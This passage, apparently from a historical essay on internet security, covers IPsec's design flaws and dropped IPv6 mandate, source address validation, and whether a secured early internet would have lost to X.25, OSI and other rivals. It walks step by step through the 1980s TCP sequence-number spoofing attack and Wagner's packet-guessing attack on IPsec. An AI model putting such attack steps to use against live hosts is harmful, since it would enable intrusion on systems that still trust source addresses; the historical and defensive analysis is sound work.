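This attack required an account, so it was no threat to two personal computers with one user each. But many people at universities still shared large Unix hosts in the 1990s. David Wagner found another attack that needed no account and could reveal a password as somebody typed it. In a remote session, each typed character usually travels in its own packet. Under some settings, an intruder could replace the last encrypted block with one that would decrypt to a guessed character. The host sent an acknowledgement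 if the guess was right and silently discarded the packet if it was wrong. The intruder could detect the acknowledgement without being able to read it. The attack took at most 256 guesses per character, but the intruder first had to collect as many as 17 million encrypted blocks with known contents.

A check value calculated from the whole packet defeats the cut-and-paste attack, because a packet made of two pieces has the wrong value. Bellovin called encryption without such a check "all but useless". The IETF replaced ESP with a version that had room for both a check value and a sequence number, but users could still turn the check off. An earlier attack by Paterson and Yau had relied on flaws in the Linux version. In 2007 Degabriele and Paterson attacked the standards themselves, with the check off, in *Attacking the IPsec Standards in Encryption-only Configurations*.

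Bellovin attributes most of these mistakes to the working group's lack of expertise in cryptography. Theorists had tried to warn its members, but the theorists were less involved in the group, and when a standards body does much of its work in person, its members listen mostly to those who attend.

### The fight over key exchange

The 1995 standard called for a separate protocol to agree on keys but did not define one. Until the IETF chose one, the only standard way to get a key into a host was for somebody to enter it by hand. An office with 100 computers has 4,950 pairs of computers. If every pair used IPsec, each pair would need one association in each direction, and staff would have to enter each association at both ends, for a total of 19,800 entries.

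One proposal, SKIP, did not require hosts to exchange any messages before the first packet. Each host would have a certificate for a Diffie-Hellman public number, so any two hosts could immediately calculate a shared key. Each packet would carry its own traffic key, encrypted with the shared one. This resembles the scheme that the ARPANET could have run from its host table in 1983. But all hosts had to use the same prime number permanently, and two hosts could not negotiate which cipher to use. Sun, the computer company behind SKIP, had recently suffered what Bellovin calls a "security disaster" with badly chosen Diffie-Hellman numbers.

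The working group was bitterly divided and could not decide, so the IETF's director for security had to choose. He rejected SKIP mainly because users could not change the numbers in its key exchange. But the ability to change such numbers did not ensure that people would. In 2015, the researchers who found the Logjam attack reported that about 90 per cent of the IPsec VPNs they could reach still supported the same 1,024-bit prime.

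IKE, the winning key exchange protocol, combined an NSA framework called ISAKMP with cryptography that the IETF added. Many members of the group preferred a rival called Photuris, which lost partly because of personality conflicts. By then, nobody had the energy to propose anything else.

Bellovin calls IKE a "disaster". It had so many modes and options that administrators struggled to configure it, and products from different companies often failed to work together. It also had serious bugs, including one that kept hosts from negotiating newer hash functions properly. The IETF later adopted a somewhat simpler version, IKEv2. Bellovin and others had proposed a different replacement, Just Fast Keying, which the IETF accepted at one meeting and dropped at the next.

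Even a simple key exchange would have left the old problem of identity, since ordinary users had no certificates.

### Obstacles on the network

While the IETF was arguing about keys, network address translators (NATs) were making IPsec harder to use. Many homes and offices installed these devices, which let several computers share one public address. A NAT rewrites the address in each packet it forwards. Under AH, this change looks like tampering, so the receiver rejects the packet. ESP allows the address in the outer header to change, but it hides the port numbers that a NAT uses to direct replies to the right computer. Engineers eventually solved this by placing the encrypted packets inside UDP packets, which NATs can handle. UDP is a simple alternative to TCP.

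Firewalls caused a similar problem. A firewall usually filters packets by port number and sometimes by the data they carry. Encryption hides both, so a cautious administrator may block encrypted packets.

Firewalls explain the failure of the IPsec requirement better than NATs do, because IPv6 networks have firewalls just as IPv4 networks do. NATs explain little of it, since IPv6 has enough addresses for every computer to have its own without one.

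Programs also could not easily check whether IPsec was protecting their connections, especially when a separate device did the encrypting. Keromytis and colleagues gave their software an interface that let a program request protection for a connection, but the IETF did not generally standardise such interfaces. A banking program that had to run on many systems could not rely on IPsec being active, so it still needed its own encryption.

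### From requirement to recommendation

The IPv6 working group made IPsec mandatory soon after the first specifications appeared, according to Keromytis and colleagues. Atkinson's 1996 draft required every IPv6 node to implement the standard algorithms for the Authentication Header (AH). Atkinson expected AH to be available even in countries that restricted encryption.

IETF documents use "MUST" for an absolute requirement and "SHOULD" for something implementers may omit for a good reason. *IPv6 Node Requirements* (Loughney, 2006) still used MUST for the IPsec architecture and for both AH and ESP. It also required nodes to let people enter keys by hand. But automated key exchange was only a SHOULD in most circumstances, although the IPsec architecture called for both manual and automated keying. A manufacturer could read this as permission to sell a product that had all of IPsec's ciphers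 but no practical way to supply them with keys.

The requirement ended in December 2011, when a new edition of *IPv6 Node Requirements* (Jankiewicz, 2011) reduced IPsec to a SHOULD. It explained that security in practice also depends on distributing keys, managing certificates and following sound procedures, and that a weakness in any of these can undermine the rest. People were already using other protections, such as TLS for the web and SSH for remote logins, and IPsec was unlikely to replace them. Some devices, such as small sensors, were also too limited to run all of IPsec.

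In a mailing-list discussion that month, Jan Zorz disagreed, arguing that IPsec should stay mandatory for everything except low-power devices. Gont (2011) replied that the old requirement had mostly been "words on paper", and pointed out that requiring the full IPsec architecture would also mean requiring IKEv2. The IETF could not fine manufacturers or take products off the market, and companies had been selling IPv6 equipment without IPsec for years.

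Beckman (2015), by contrast, wrote that the "vast majority" of IPv6 nodes on the internet had IPsec. Neither Gont nor Beckman gave figures, and both may have been right, since Gont was describing the years before 2011 and Beckman was describing 2015. If Beckman was right, the failure of packet encryption is even more striking, because most hosts had the software but their owners did not use it.

The recommendation has not changed since. *IPv6 Node Requirements* (Chown, 2019) kept IPsec as a SHOULD, and so does a draft of the next edition (Chown, 2026). The 2006 and 2011 editions were informational documents, but the 2019 edition is a "Best Current Practice", which gives the weakened requirement a higher status.

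### Where IPsec succeeded

IPsec did become popular for VPNs. In Bellovin's words, "we did not get ubiquitous network-layer crypto, but we did get VPNs."

He had recommended something like this in 1996. The attacks he had found made him "very nervous" about encrypting packets between ordinary hosts, particularly those with many users. He advised using IPsec mainly between routers, together with a firewall, or to connect a travelling employee's computer to the office. It might also do for two single-user computers, though he thought the risk there was quite high. For everything else, he wanted each connection to have its own key, which would have moved the encryption closer to TCP.

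VPNs avoided most of the problems that held IPsec back elsewhere. A company with 20 offices and 5,000 computers needs IPsec only on its 20 gateways. If every branch connects to head office, the company has to set up just 19 links. It owns both ends of each link, so it can choose the same options for both, install the keys and configure its firewalls to let the packets through. It also benefits immediately, even if nobody else on the internet uses IPsec.

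This is much the same arrangement as the military's Private Line Interface of the 1970s, and it likewise leaves data unencrypted between the gateway and the computers behind it.

Most of these VPNs ran over IPv4, which carried nearly all of the internet's traffic while the requirement was in force. IPsec was therefore used most where it was optional, by organisations that needed it. Requiring it in IPv6 led few people to switch it on.

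At first, IPsec was little used partly because it was slow. When Keromytis and colleagues sent test packets between two Pentium PCs in 1997, authentication barely affected the response time, but encryption, especially triple DES, slowed it considerably. By 2006, encryption took up little of an ordinary PC's time, but IPsec between ordinary hosts was still uncommon. The lack of keys was a more lasting problem, because a host with IPsec but no keys sends its packets unencrypted, just as it would without IPsec.

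The IPv6 requirement might have worked better if the IETF had told hosts to encrypt by default whenever the other side could, without first checking identities. The IETF later defined an unauthenticated form of IPsec, Better-Than-Nothing Security, but never made it part of the IPv6 requirements. The history of IPv6 is therefore strong evidence against a rule that only makes manufacturers include encryption, but we can learn little from it about a rule that turns encryption on.

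### IPv6 and the internet of 1978

The IPv6 requirement is weaker evidence about what would have happened if the designers of TCP/IP had included encryption in 1978, because IPv6 spread very slowly. At the end of 2011, when the requirement ended, fewer than 1 per cent of Google's users connected over IPv6, so the requirement could not have made IPsec common. But the slow spread of IPv6 does not fully explain why IPsec remained rare, because IPsec was also available for IPv4 and ordinary hosts rarely used it there either.

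IPsec also had competitors. Netscape had built encryption into its web browser by the time the first IPsec standard appeared, and TLS, the successor to Netscape's protocol, met the most urgent demand by protecting payments and passwords on websites. Neither the web nor TLS existed in 1978, so programmers who wanted encryption would have had good reason to use whatever the network provided, and they might never have developed separate systems for the web, mail and remote logins.

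The most important difference is that the IETF of the 1990s lacked ARPA's power to make every site turn on encryption and get its keys from a central server. NATs and commercial firewalls also did not exist in 1978, and if encrypted packets had already been normal, the designers of these devices would have had to support them.

The technical errors in IPsec are more relevant to 1978. Its designers could draw on two decades of published cryptography, as well as SP3 and swIPe, but their first version was still seriously flawed. A committee working in 1978 could easily have made equally bad mistakes. Such mistakes were not inevitable, though, since Stephen Kent's 1976 design already had the protection against copied blocks that IPsec lacked in 1995.

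## Cheap checks that needed no encryption

Unlike IPsec, which was no use to a host without keys, source address validation needs no keys or encryption. A router checks that each packet's source address fits the line it arrived on, which catches many false addresses. This check is the best candidate for a protection that the early internet could have supported but did without.

### How a router checks a source address

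A provider's router already knows which addresses belong to the customer at the end of each line, because it has to deliver packets to them. Source address validation uses the same information for packets travelling the other way:

1. A packet arrives on a customer's line.
2. The router looks up the addresses assigned to that customer.
3. If the packet's source address is one of them, the router forwards the packet. Otherwise it drops it.

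Suppose a college in Boston has the 256 addresses that begin with 192.0.2, and a laboratory in Los Angeles has the 256 that begin with 198.51.100. A student's computer at 192.0.2.7 sends a packet under its own address, and the router on the college's line forwards it. If the same computer gives its address as 198.51.100.9, the router drops the packet. But if it uses 192.0.2.50, the address of a professor's computer, the packet gets through, because the router checks only that the address belongs to the college.

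The check would have taken very little computing time. In the 1980s many routers were ordinary computers. Bellovin recalls in *A Look Back at “Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”* that his colleagues at Bell Labs usually made a router by putting a second Ethernet board into a VAX or a Sun workstation. Comparing an address with one block of addresses takes about five machine instructions. If we allow 50 instructions per packet, a VAX running a million instructions a second would have needed 50 microseconds. A 50 kbit/s line full of the smallest TCP packets, 40 bytes each, carries 156 packets a second. Checking them all would have used less than 1 per cent of the processor's time. On a 1.5 Mbit/s line the check would have used 23 per cent with the smallest packets, but only 1 per cent with packets of 1,000 bytes. Encrypting one 1,000-byte packet with Matt Bishop's fast DES code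 would have taken the same VAX almost 0.3 seconds, nearly 6,000 times as long as the check.

The check becomes unreliable further from the sender. A router in the middle of the network has no list of customers for each line. It can only look up the source address as if it were a destination, and see whether a reply would leave by the line on which the packet arrived. Suppose the Boston college sends packets through one provider and receives replies through another. A distant router may then receive a packet with a genuine source address from the first provider's direction, find that the reply would go towards the second, and drop the packet. The router could instead accept packets from any line that might lead to the college, but in the middle of the network that may be almost every line.

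The IETF published separate advice for networks with several providers in 2004. *Three Years in the Life of the Spoofer Project* (Luckie) acknowledges that the check is not always straightforward to set up. Newer methods are still prone to inaccuracy when only some networks use them, according to *Source Address Validation Enhanced by Network Controller* (Tong, Lin and Wang, 2026). The check therefore belongs near the sender, and operators do put it there. *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, of the outgoing-packet checks that could be located, 96 per cent were within two steps of the source.

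### The ARPANET supplied the source address itself

An ARPANET host could not put a false source address in a message's header, called a leader, because the leader had no space for one. The host wrote a 96-bit leader, in which 24 bits identified the destination host and its packet switch. According to Bolt Beranek and Newman's 1978 manual, the network changed the leader when the message arrived, so that the same 24 bits identified the host and switch that had sent it. Each host had its own cable to a switch, so the switch could identify the sending host by the cable the message came in on.

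An IP packet crossed the ARPANET as the data inside such a message, and the switches did not check its addresses. The receiver therefore got two source addresses, one from the network and one from the sender. If both hosts were on the ARPANET, the receiver could easily have compared the two, since an ARPANET host's IP address contained its host and switch numbers. If the packet came from a university's Ethernet, the leader identified only the gateway that had passed the packet to the ARPANET.

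IP in effect gave up a check that the ARPANET had. IP's designers could not have kept the check in the same form, because IP also had to work over Ethernets and radio networks, where a host's address did not depend on which cable it used. But they could have made each gateway perform a similar check for the network behind it, as an ARPANET switch did for its hosts.

BBN was still designing checks of this kind in November 1981, two months after the final IP and TCP standards came out. Malis (1981), in *The ARPANET 1822L Host Access Protocol*, proposed names for hosts that would stay the same when a host moved. A central administrator would decide where each name was valid, and BBN's operations centre would send the list to the switches. When a host connected, it would declare its names, and its switch would accept only those on the list for that connection. The older switches lacked the memory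 for the new programs and tables, so the scheme required a newer model. A gateway that checked only the networks directly behind it would have needed a much shorter table.

The engineer Jack Haverty (2022), in *History of duplicate address tests*, recalls a 1980s list of "things we need to do" that included making sure an IP source address was genuine. He and his colleagues expected this to be difficult, to take more computing power than they had, and to require protocols that did not yet exist. They also thought an experimental network could manage without it, as long as somebody could add it later. But Haverty wanted every machine along the route to be able to verify any part of a header that it used, which would have required cryptography. His objections have little force against a table lookup at the edge of the network.

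### What Denning asked for in 1972

The "caller ID" that Peter Denning remembers people debating in January 1972 was different from source address validation. Denning told Xconomy that people could try to log in to his computer from elsewhere, and the network did not identify them. He wanted to know who was calling, not just which computer the packets came from, and source address validation would not have shown him that. The majority objected that people had a right to be anonymous, which is a serious argument against naming users but a weak one against checking an address that every packet shows anyway.

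Xconomy's opening claim that the internet "nearly came with built-in caller ID" goes too far. The debate took place at a town-hall session of a seminar on operating systems, about a year before design of the internet began. The account depends on Denning's memory of a meeting 47 years earlier, and he did not explain how the network would have verified anyone's identity. Public-key cryptography was still secret or unknown, so each site would have had to vouch for its own users, or the switches would have had to require passwords, as BBN was preparing to do for dial-in users in 1974.

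### Guessing TCP's sequence numbers

TCP also checks source addresses, though it wasn't designed to. When two hosts open a connection, each picks a starting number for counting the data it will send, and the other has to repeat that number back. A host that gives a false source address never sees the other host's number, because the reply goes to the address's real owner. The number has 32 bits, so a blind guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right.

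Berkeley Unix made the starting number easy to predict, because it went up by 128 every second and by 64 with each new connection. In *A Weakness in the 4.2BSD Unix TCP/IP Software* (1985), Robert Morris, who released the worm almost four years later, described how an intruder could exploit this. Computers running this version of Unix trusted certain other computers, which they recognised by source address, and let users of those computers run commands on them without a password.

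Bellovin publicised the attack in a 1989 paper. Suppose a server in Boston trusts a second computer in the same building, and an intruder in Denver wants to run a command on the server:

1. Denver opens an ordinary connection to the server and sees its starting number, say 1,000,000.
2. Denver asks for another connection, this time with the trusted computer's address as the source.
3. The server sends its new starting number to the trusted computer. Denver does not see it, but can work out that it is 1,000,064, or 1,000,192 if the number has gone up once more in the meantime.
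4. Denver sends back the predicted number, again under the false address, and the server concludes that it is connected to the trusted computer.
5. Denver sends a command, and the server runs it.

The trusted computer would normally stop the attack at step 3 by sending the server a message that it had not requested a connection. Morris used a fault in the Berkeley software to block that message. An intruder could also wait until the trusted computer was down for maintenance.

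Following the TCP standard exactly would not have been enough. The standard required the initial sequence number to increase 250,000 times a second. Bellovin assumed that an intruder could measure the delay to the server to within 10 milliseconds, which leaves 2,500 possible numbers. At five seconds per attempt, the intruder would have a reasonable chance of success after about two hours and would almost certainly succeed within a day.

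As a remedy, Bellovin suggested in 1989 that the server run a simple counter through DES with a secret key and use the result as the starting number. This does not encrypt any messages. The other host does not need the key or any new software, and the packets look the same as before. The server has to run DES only once per connection, which took 2.3 milliseconds on a computer as fast as a VAX. A VAX accepting 100 connections an hour would have spent less than a quarter of a second per hour running DES, or under three seconds with the slow DES routine that came with Unix.

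Export law would have made this remedy awkward, because Berkeley's developers were removing encryption from the copies they sent abroad. Bellovin's eventual fix, published in 1996 as RFC 1948, avoids DES. It calculates the starting number as M + F(addresses, ports, secret), where M is the standard's fast-running counter and F is a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its inputs irreversibly. The intruder in Denver can still learn the starting number for Denver's address, but that doesn't help predict the one for the trusted computer.

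For almost ten years, few people took the attack seriously. Bellovin had heard that analysts in the classified world had studied TCP's sequence numbers and concluded that such attacks were not feasible. Then Kevin Mitnick used Morris's method against the computers of Tsutomu Shimomura, a security researcher. In *More on the new CERT advisory*, Bellovin (1995) had to explain to confused readers that the attack in the latest warning was the one from 1985. A Network World Fusion column complained in 2001 that software vendors had generally fixed the flaw after the attack on Shimomura but had not added the further protections Bellovin recommended.

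A vendor could have fixed its own computers in 1985 without anyone else's cooperation, so the delay had little to do with the difficulty of coordinating a large network. Bellovin thinks the underlying design mistake was assuming that TCP's sequence numbers provided security, which TCP was never meant to provide. He also calls it a major flaw that Berkeley's software trusted a computer because of its address. Asking for a password would have avoided that flaw, but anyone listening on an unencrypted network could have read the password.

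### What the checks would have missed

If every network had checked the source addresses on its outgoing packets, Mitnick's attack would have failed at the first router, even with predictable sequence numbers. The check would also have stopped attackers from flooding a victim with replies to queries sent under the victim's address. Floods from false addresses became a serious problem in 1996 and are still common. *Aliens Among Us* (Anghel, 2026) reports that nearly half of attacks on the network and transport layers involve spoofed packets.

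The check would probably not have cut flooding by half, because attackers could have switched to hijacked computers that use their real addresses. But victims could then have identified the networks the packets came from and asked those networks' operators to disconnect the computers responsible.

Neither check stops an attacker on the same Ethernet as the victim. In the mid-1980s Haverty's team wrote a testing tool called Flakeway, which claimed another computer's address on the local network and so received all of its traffic. A router would not have detected this, because the address did belong to that network. Flakeway took a day or two to program. The team reported the weakness to the IETF, but the tool still worked when Haverty tried it again in the early 1990s.

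Someone who can read the packets also doesn't need to guess sequence numbers. The intruders who collected passwords in the early 1990s did not have to send any false packets, and the Morris worm used real addresses. Attacks on routing can defeat the address check too. Bellovin describes spammers who announce a false route to a block of addresses, send junk mail from those addresses, and then withdraw the route. Replies reach the spammers while the route lasts, so TCP works normally.

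The address check protects against one attack that good sequence numbers do not prevent. In 2004 the researcher Watson pointed out that a forged packet can cut off a connection if its sequence number falls anywhere in the range the receiver will accept. On many computers this takes fewer than 131,072 attempts, which an attacker with a 1.5 Mbit/s line can make in about 28 seconds.

### Whose network the check protects

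A provider that checks its customers' packets mainly protects other people's networks and remains just as exposed to false packets from other networks. It also has to set up the check, keep the lists of addresses current and deal with complaints when a mistake blocks a customer. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, identify this kind of collective-action problem as one reason secure protocols spread slowly even when they are affordable.

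The IETF described the check in RFC 2267 in 1998 and made it a recommended practice in RFC 2827 in 2000, but could not force anyone to follow it. Only 1.6 per cent of networks had joined MANRS, an industry initiative that also recommends the check, by the time Wang and colleagues wrote.

CAIDA, a research group in San Diego, measures the result through volunteers who install a program that sends packets with false source addresses to CAIDA's servers. If a packet arrives, the volunteer's network did not stop it. The table compares the figures for November 2026 in CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*, which cover the previous year's tests, with those Wang and colleagues collected in January 2026. An outgoing check stops a network's own users from spoofing, and an incoming check stops outsiders from posing as computers inside the network.

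| Check | Source | Networks tested | Always found | Sometimes found | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing, IPv4 | CAIDA | 777 | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| Outgoing, IPv4 | Wang and colleagues | 2,648 | 11% | 3% | 86% |
| Outgoing, IPv6 | CAIDA | 842 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Outgoing, IPv6 | Wang and colleagues | 481 | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| Incoming, IPv4 | Wang and colleagues | 38,039 | 4% | 30% | 67% |

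The two IPv4 figures for outgoing packets differ mainly because the researchers chose their networks differently. Wang and colleagues tested many networks from outside, by looking for misconfigured devices that forward a packet without changing its source address. One of their methods can detect only networks that lack the check. CAIDA relied on volunteers, who probably care more about security than most people and may use better-run networks. Wang and colleagues also had to rely on volunteers for IPv6, and there the two sources roughly agree. For IPv4, the true share of networks that always check is probably between 11 and 74 per cent.

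Even publicly naming the networks at fault works slowly. CAIDA sends network operators a monthly list of networks that let out packets with false source addresses. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025) includes a network called ACS-INTERNET, which CAIDA first detected doing this in September 2016. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists it as fixed, almost nine and a half years after the first detection.

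But incentives do not fully explain why networks lack these checks. The incoming check protects the operator's own computers, and would have stopped the attack on the Boston server without help from any other network. Bellovin recommended it in 1989, yet two-thirds of the IPv4 networks that Wang and colleagues tested still showed no sign of it. Part of the reason may be that fewer programs now trust a computer based on its address, which makes this kind of impersonation less useful.

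### A condition of connection

The mid-1980s would have been the best time for a sponsor to require the outgoing check everywhere. Bellovin describes the internet of that time as a single core with various outer networks attached. The core's gateways exchanged routes with each outer network through a known gateway, so they could have kept a list of the addresses behind each one and dropped packets from any other address. Because there were few alternative routes, they would seldom have dropped legitimate packets. The Defense Department decided who could connect to the ARPANET and could have added an address check as a modest condition. Denning's group, for example, needed approval from the ARPANET's overseers before CSNET, a network for computer science departments, could send packets across it.

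The check would have become harder to enforce as networks connected to one another in ways that bypassed the core. But commercial traffic remained restricted until 1995, so the internet's public sponsors were still setting conditions of use in the early 1990s. They could probably have required the check for networks with a single connection and exempted more complicated ones.

After 1995, a provider could have dropped the check without asking a sponsor. But many might have kept it if it had already been a standard setting in their routers, since turning it off would have taken some effort. Before then, the sponsors' main problem was a lack of urgency. They had Morris's report from 1985 and Bellovin's paper from 1989, but the first widely publicised attack came only at the end of 1994, a few months before the restrictions on commercial traffic ended.

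## Whether a secured network would have lost to its rivals

An address check would have put very little burden on the early internet's sites. Encryption and keys would have taken processor time, equipment and staff, and some people who worked on the internet doubt that it could have handled these extra demands. Vint Cerf thinks the network might never have caught on, and David Rosenthal thinks the ARPANET might never have worked well enough to become the internet. If they are right, people would have joined some other network, which might have been no safer.

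### How far a security cost delays growth

A newcomer gains more from a network that already has many members. Suppose a newcomer gains b from each existing member, and joining costs c, plus s if the network is secured. People then join of their own accord once membership passes c/b on an unsecured network, or (c + s)/b on a secured one. With the invented values b = 1, c = 100 and s = 50, these thresholds are 100 and 150 members. A network with 120 members therefore keeps growing if it is unsecured and stalls if it is secured, but one with 200 keeps growing either way.

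*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) uses a more general model in which costs and benefits vary from person to person. In this model too, a whole group can stay out of a network even though they would all gain if they all joined, because nobody gains by joining first.

A sponsor can get a network past this point by ordering or paying people to join. Between August 1981 and August 1983, the number of hosts on the internet's official register grew by about 62 per cent a year. At that rate, a network grows from 100 members to 150 in ten months.

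The delay is longer if each new member adds less value than the one before, which is likely because people mostly want to reach colleagues in their own field. Ozment and Schechter prefer a formula by Odlyzko and Tilly, in which a network's value to each member grows with the logarithm of its size. If we adjust the formula so that an unsecured network still needs 100 members, a secured one needs 100^1.5, or 1,000. Growing from 100 to 1,000 members at the same rate takes almost five years.

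To be as attractive as a competing unsecured network that is otherwise identical, a secured network needs 50 more members under the simple formula and ten times as many under the logarithmic one. A modest security cost could therefore determine which of two closely matched networks wins.

But this model assumes that security is worth nothing to the members. If they valued it at 50, the handicap would disappear. TCP/IP's real rivals also had costs, so it could have been somewhat more expensive and still been better value.

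### X.25 and the traceable caller

X.25 was a standard for connecting computers to public packet networks, which national telephone authorities ran in many countries. Their standards committee published it in 1976, a year after rejecting a rival design from Cerf and the French engineer Louis Pouzin. The committee considered that design too risky and untested, according to IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*. Under X.25, a computer first asked the network to set up a connection, much like a telephone call, so the network knew the addresses at both ends.

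X.25 had more access control than TCP/IP, though it did not itself encrypt anything. *CCITT Packet Switched Networking Standards* (Dintzis, 1992) lists closed user groups, which limited who could call whom, and a 1984 revision that let users identify themselves with passwords. The network could also report the charge for each call. Billing probably explains much of the access control, because an operator that charges for calls has to know who is making them.

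A 1986 break-in at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California tested these controls. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how the laboratory watched and traced the intruder. When he came in over X.25 lines, the network company Tymnet found the full calling addresses within seconds of an attack. These led to universities in Bremen and Karlsruhe and to a public dial-up modem in another German city. An internet operator could not have relied on a packet's source address in this way.

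Even so, the whole trace took nearly a year. The intruder had reached the modem by telephone, and technicians needed a long call to find his line, so the laboratory planted fake files about missile defence to keep him connected. Meanwhile, he tried to enter about 450 computers and got into more than 30. On about 5 per cent of the machines he tried, a standard account name and password let him in. X.25's ability to show which line a call came from could not protect a host with a bad password.

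These networks were good value for somebody with a terminal. The Christian Science Monitor's *Excerpt From `The Cuckoo's Egg'*, from Stoll's book about the case, explains that Tymnet's customers could use a distant computer for the price of a local call. But Dave Crocker (2025), in *X.25*, recalls that connecting a host directly was expensive, and that dial-in users could not run flexible services between equal computers. The fastest class of service in Dintzis's list ran at 48 kbit/s, no faster than an ARPANET line.

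By 1992 X.25 networks were running in 20 countries and territories, including the Soviet Union and South Africa, so identifying callers had evidently not stopped them from spreading. They later lost their customers to the internet, but their charges, low speeds and poor support for new services are enough to explain the loss.

### IBM's and DEC's networks

Large companies could also buy a network from their computer manufacturer. IBM launched its Systems Network Architecture (SNA) in 1974, and Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold DECnet. IBM offered DES encryption for SNA as an optional extra, and DEC sold Ethernet encryption boxes, so customers could buy encryption from the same supplier as the network.

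Most users probably did without security. Carpenter remembers that the early attacks on CERN came mainly through DECnet, so DECnet, TCP/IP's main rival in many laboratories, was hardly safer.

The main drawback of these networks was their dependence on one manufacturer, which had nothing to do with how much security they offered. General Motors had dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers, with largely incompatible equipment, and neither IBM nor DEC could connect them all. SNA and DECnet remained in use inside organisations for years, but they were poorly suited to linking organisations that had bought different computers.

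### OSI's security on paper

Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), intended as a complete set of international standards, was the rival with the most powerful backers and the most ambitious plans for security. Computer companies, European governments and eventually the US government supported it. Its security architecture appeared in 1989, a year after the X.509 certificate format, and the US government's version of OSI incorporated the NSA's SDNS protocols, including SP3.

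These protections arrived too late to have done OSI much harm, so its failure is little evidence that a secure internet would have lost to its rivals. Delegates from ten countries held the first full meeting in 1978, and every standard had to pass through four stages of drafting. The computer engineers wanted independent packets and the telephone engineers wanted connections like X.25's, so the committees put both into the standards, which made OSI larger and more complicated. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, then an OSI supporter, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. By then, few customers had ever been able to buy an OSI security product.

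OSI was also expensive. Manufacturers had to buy its standards on paper, one copy at a time, while the internet's standards were free to anyone. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told IEEE Spectrum that OSI was more complete and more elaborate than TCP/IP, "but it is expensive". Bucknall and colleagues point out that by the early 1990s many of the OSI committees were organising their own work by e-mail over TCP/IP.

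One participant, Tony Rutkowski, a former official of the International Telecommunication Union, does blame the loss on a preference for convenience over security. In *The Untold History of the First Cyber Moonshot* (Warner and Rutkowski), he says that US agencies gave up security and identity management for TCP/IP's "convenience, speed, cheapness, and reachability". He also says that the Clinton administration ended government support for OSI almost as soon as it took office. It took office in 1993, four years after Carpenter's talk, so its decision can only have ended a project that was already in trouble.

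In the same conversation, Michael Warner, a historian at US Cyber Command, says that in the mid-1990s the head of the Defense Department's communications agency reported getting about 150 e-mails a day, but only three messages a day on AUTODIN, the department's official message system. AUTODIN cost millions and employed 15,000 people. The agency head had good reason to want a secure system, yet the people who wrote to him overwhelmingly chose the easy one. But AUTODIN was built for formal messages between military offices, so e-mail would probably have beaten it for everyday notes even if e-mail had been encrypted.

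OSI also came close to a partial victory. In 1992 the internet's senior committee proposed replacing IP with an OSI protocol called CLNP, and the engineers revolted. Dave Crocker, who helped run the standards process at the time, thinks CLNP had a reasonable chance until the committee chose it prematurely (*OSI*, 2013). He describes the revolt as a dispute over who had the right to decide, and does not mention security.

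### Why TCP/IP won

Working TCP/IP software was available early, and most people got it free. ARPA and the Defense Communications Agency paid researchers to write it for popular operating systems, especially Berkeley Unix. The Internet Hall of Fame adds that engineers kept testing prototype programs against one another, and that DARPA and the National Science Foundation supported TCP/IP steadily during the 1980s.

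Noel Chiappa, another veteran, thinks such histories make too much of the standards process, as he writes in *OSI* (2013), a reply to the IEEE Spectrum article. Ordinary users did not care how a committee worked. They wanted to reach other people, and at every stage of the competition more people were already on the internet. In the model's terms, the subsidies lowered c and the head start raised the number of members.

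Encryption would not have taken away most of these advantages. The software would still have been free, at least to Americans, and it would still have connected different makes of computer. The danger was that encryption would delay TCP/IP. Suppose it had put off the 1983 changeover by two years. TCP/IP would still have been ahead of most OSI products, since the basic OSI model became an international standard only in 1984. But in 1985 the National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move gradually from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department accepted. After only a few months of use, TCP/IP would have been much easier to abandon.

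### Could ARPA have ordered security too?

On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the ARPANET's old host protocol, so its contractors had to change to TCP/IP or lose their connection. ARPA could have used the same threat to make them encrypt.

Such orders don't always work. In 1988 the US Commerce Department told government agencies that from August 1990 they could buy only computers that supported OSI, and OSI collapsed anyway. The rule covered purchases, so an agency could buy OSI software while its staff went on using TCP/IP. ARPA, by contrast, told people which protocols to use and could cut them off if they didn't comply.

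Ozment and Schechter point out that a planner who orders people to adopt a technology must either pay for it or expect resistance from those it leaves worse off. ARPA could have kept resistance low by paying for encryption software and a key distribution centre. Encryption would still have used processor time, which would have annoyed the owners of busy machines, but few would have left the network because of it.

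ARPA could have required encryption between hosts, but it probably would not have done so. In 1982 military planners had decided against it for their own unclassified users, so ARPA was unlikely to demand it of professors.

American universities would probably have complied on the ARPANET, where they depended on ARPA for the connection and often for research money. ARPA had much less control over other networks. Many universities had the source code of Berkeley Unix, so their programmers could have turned encryption off on the campus Ethernet to save time.

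Universities also exchanged mail with networks that did not use TCP/IP. A rule against accepting unprotected messages would have cut them off from people on those networks, a loss that Ozment and Schechter count separately from the price of the technology. The rule would have needed an exception for outside mail, which would then have travelled part of the way unencrypted.

Foreign sites are the most doubtful case, because many of them did not follow ARPA even without a security requirement. Muffett recalls in *Stuff To Read* that British academics in the 1980s and early 1990s mostly used TCP/IP only on their computer science department's local network, because committees had chosen other protocols for the country. Export limits would also have kept the encrypted version from many foreign users. A secured internet might have remained largely American for longer, with gateways to less protected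 networks abroad.

Foreign universities eventually joined because so many people were already on the internet. If the secured version had grown large enough in the United States, they would have joined it for the same reason. The logarithmic formula suggests this could have taken years longer, though its numbers are too artificial to estimate how many.

### The economics of shipping first

Market incentives are a more general reason to expect the unsecured network to win. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson argues that poor security often comes from incentives rather than ignorance. In information markets, a product's value depends on how many others use it, the first copy costs far more than later ones, and customers find it hard to switch. All three favour whichever company gets big first, so one that delays its product to make it secure may lose the market to a faster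 rival. Anderson calls the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many such markets.

Security can also deter the developers who make a platform useful. Customers chose Windows partly for the programs that ran on it, and compulsory security would have made those programs harder to write. Anderson and Moore's *Information Security Economics* describes how a company usually starts with little protection, wins the market, and then adds security in a form that also makes it harder for customers to leave.

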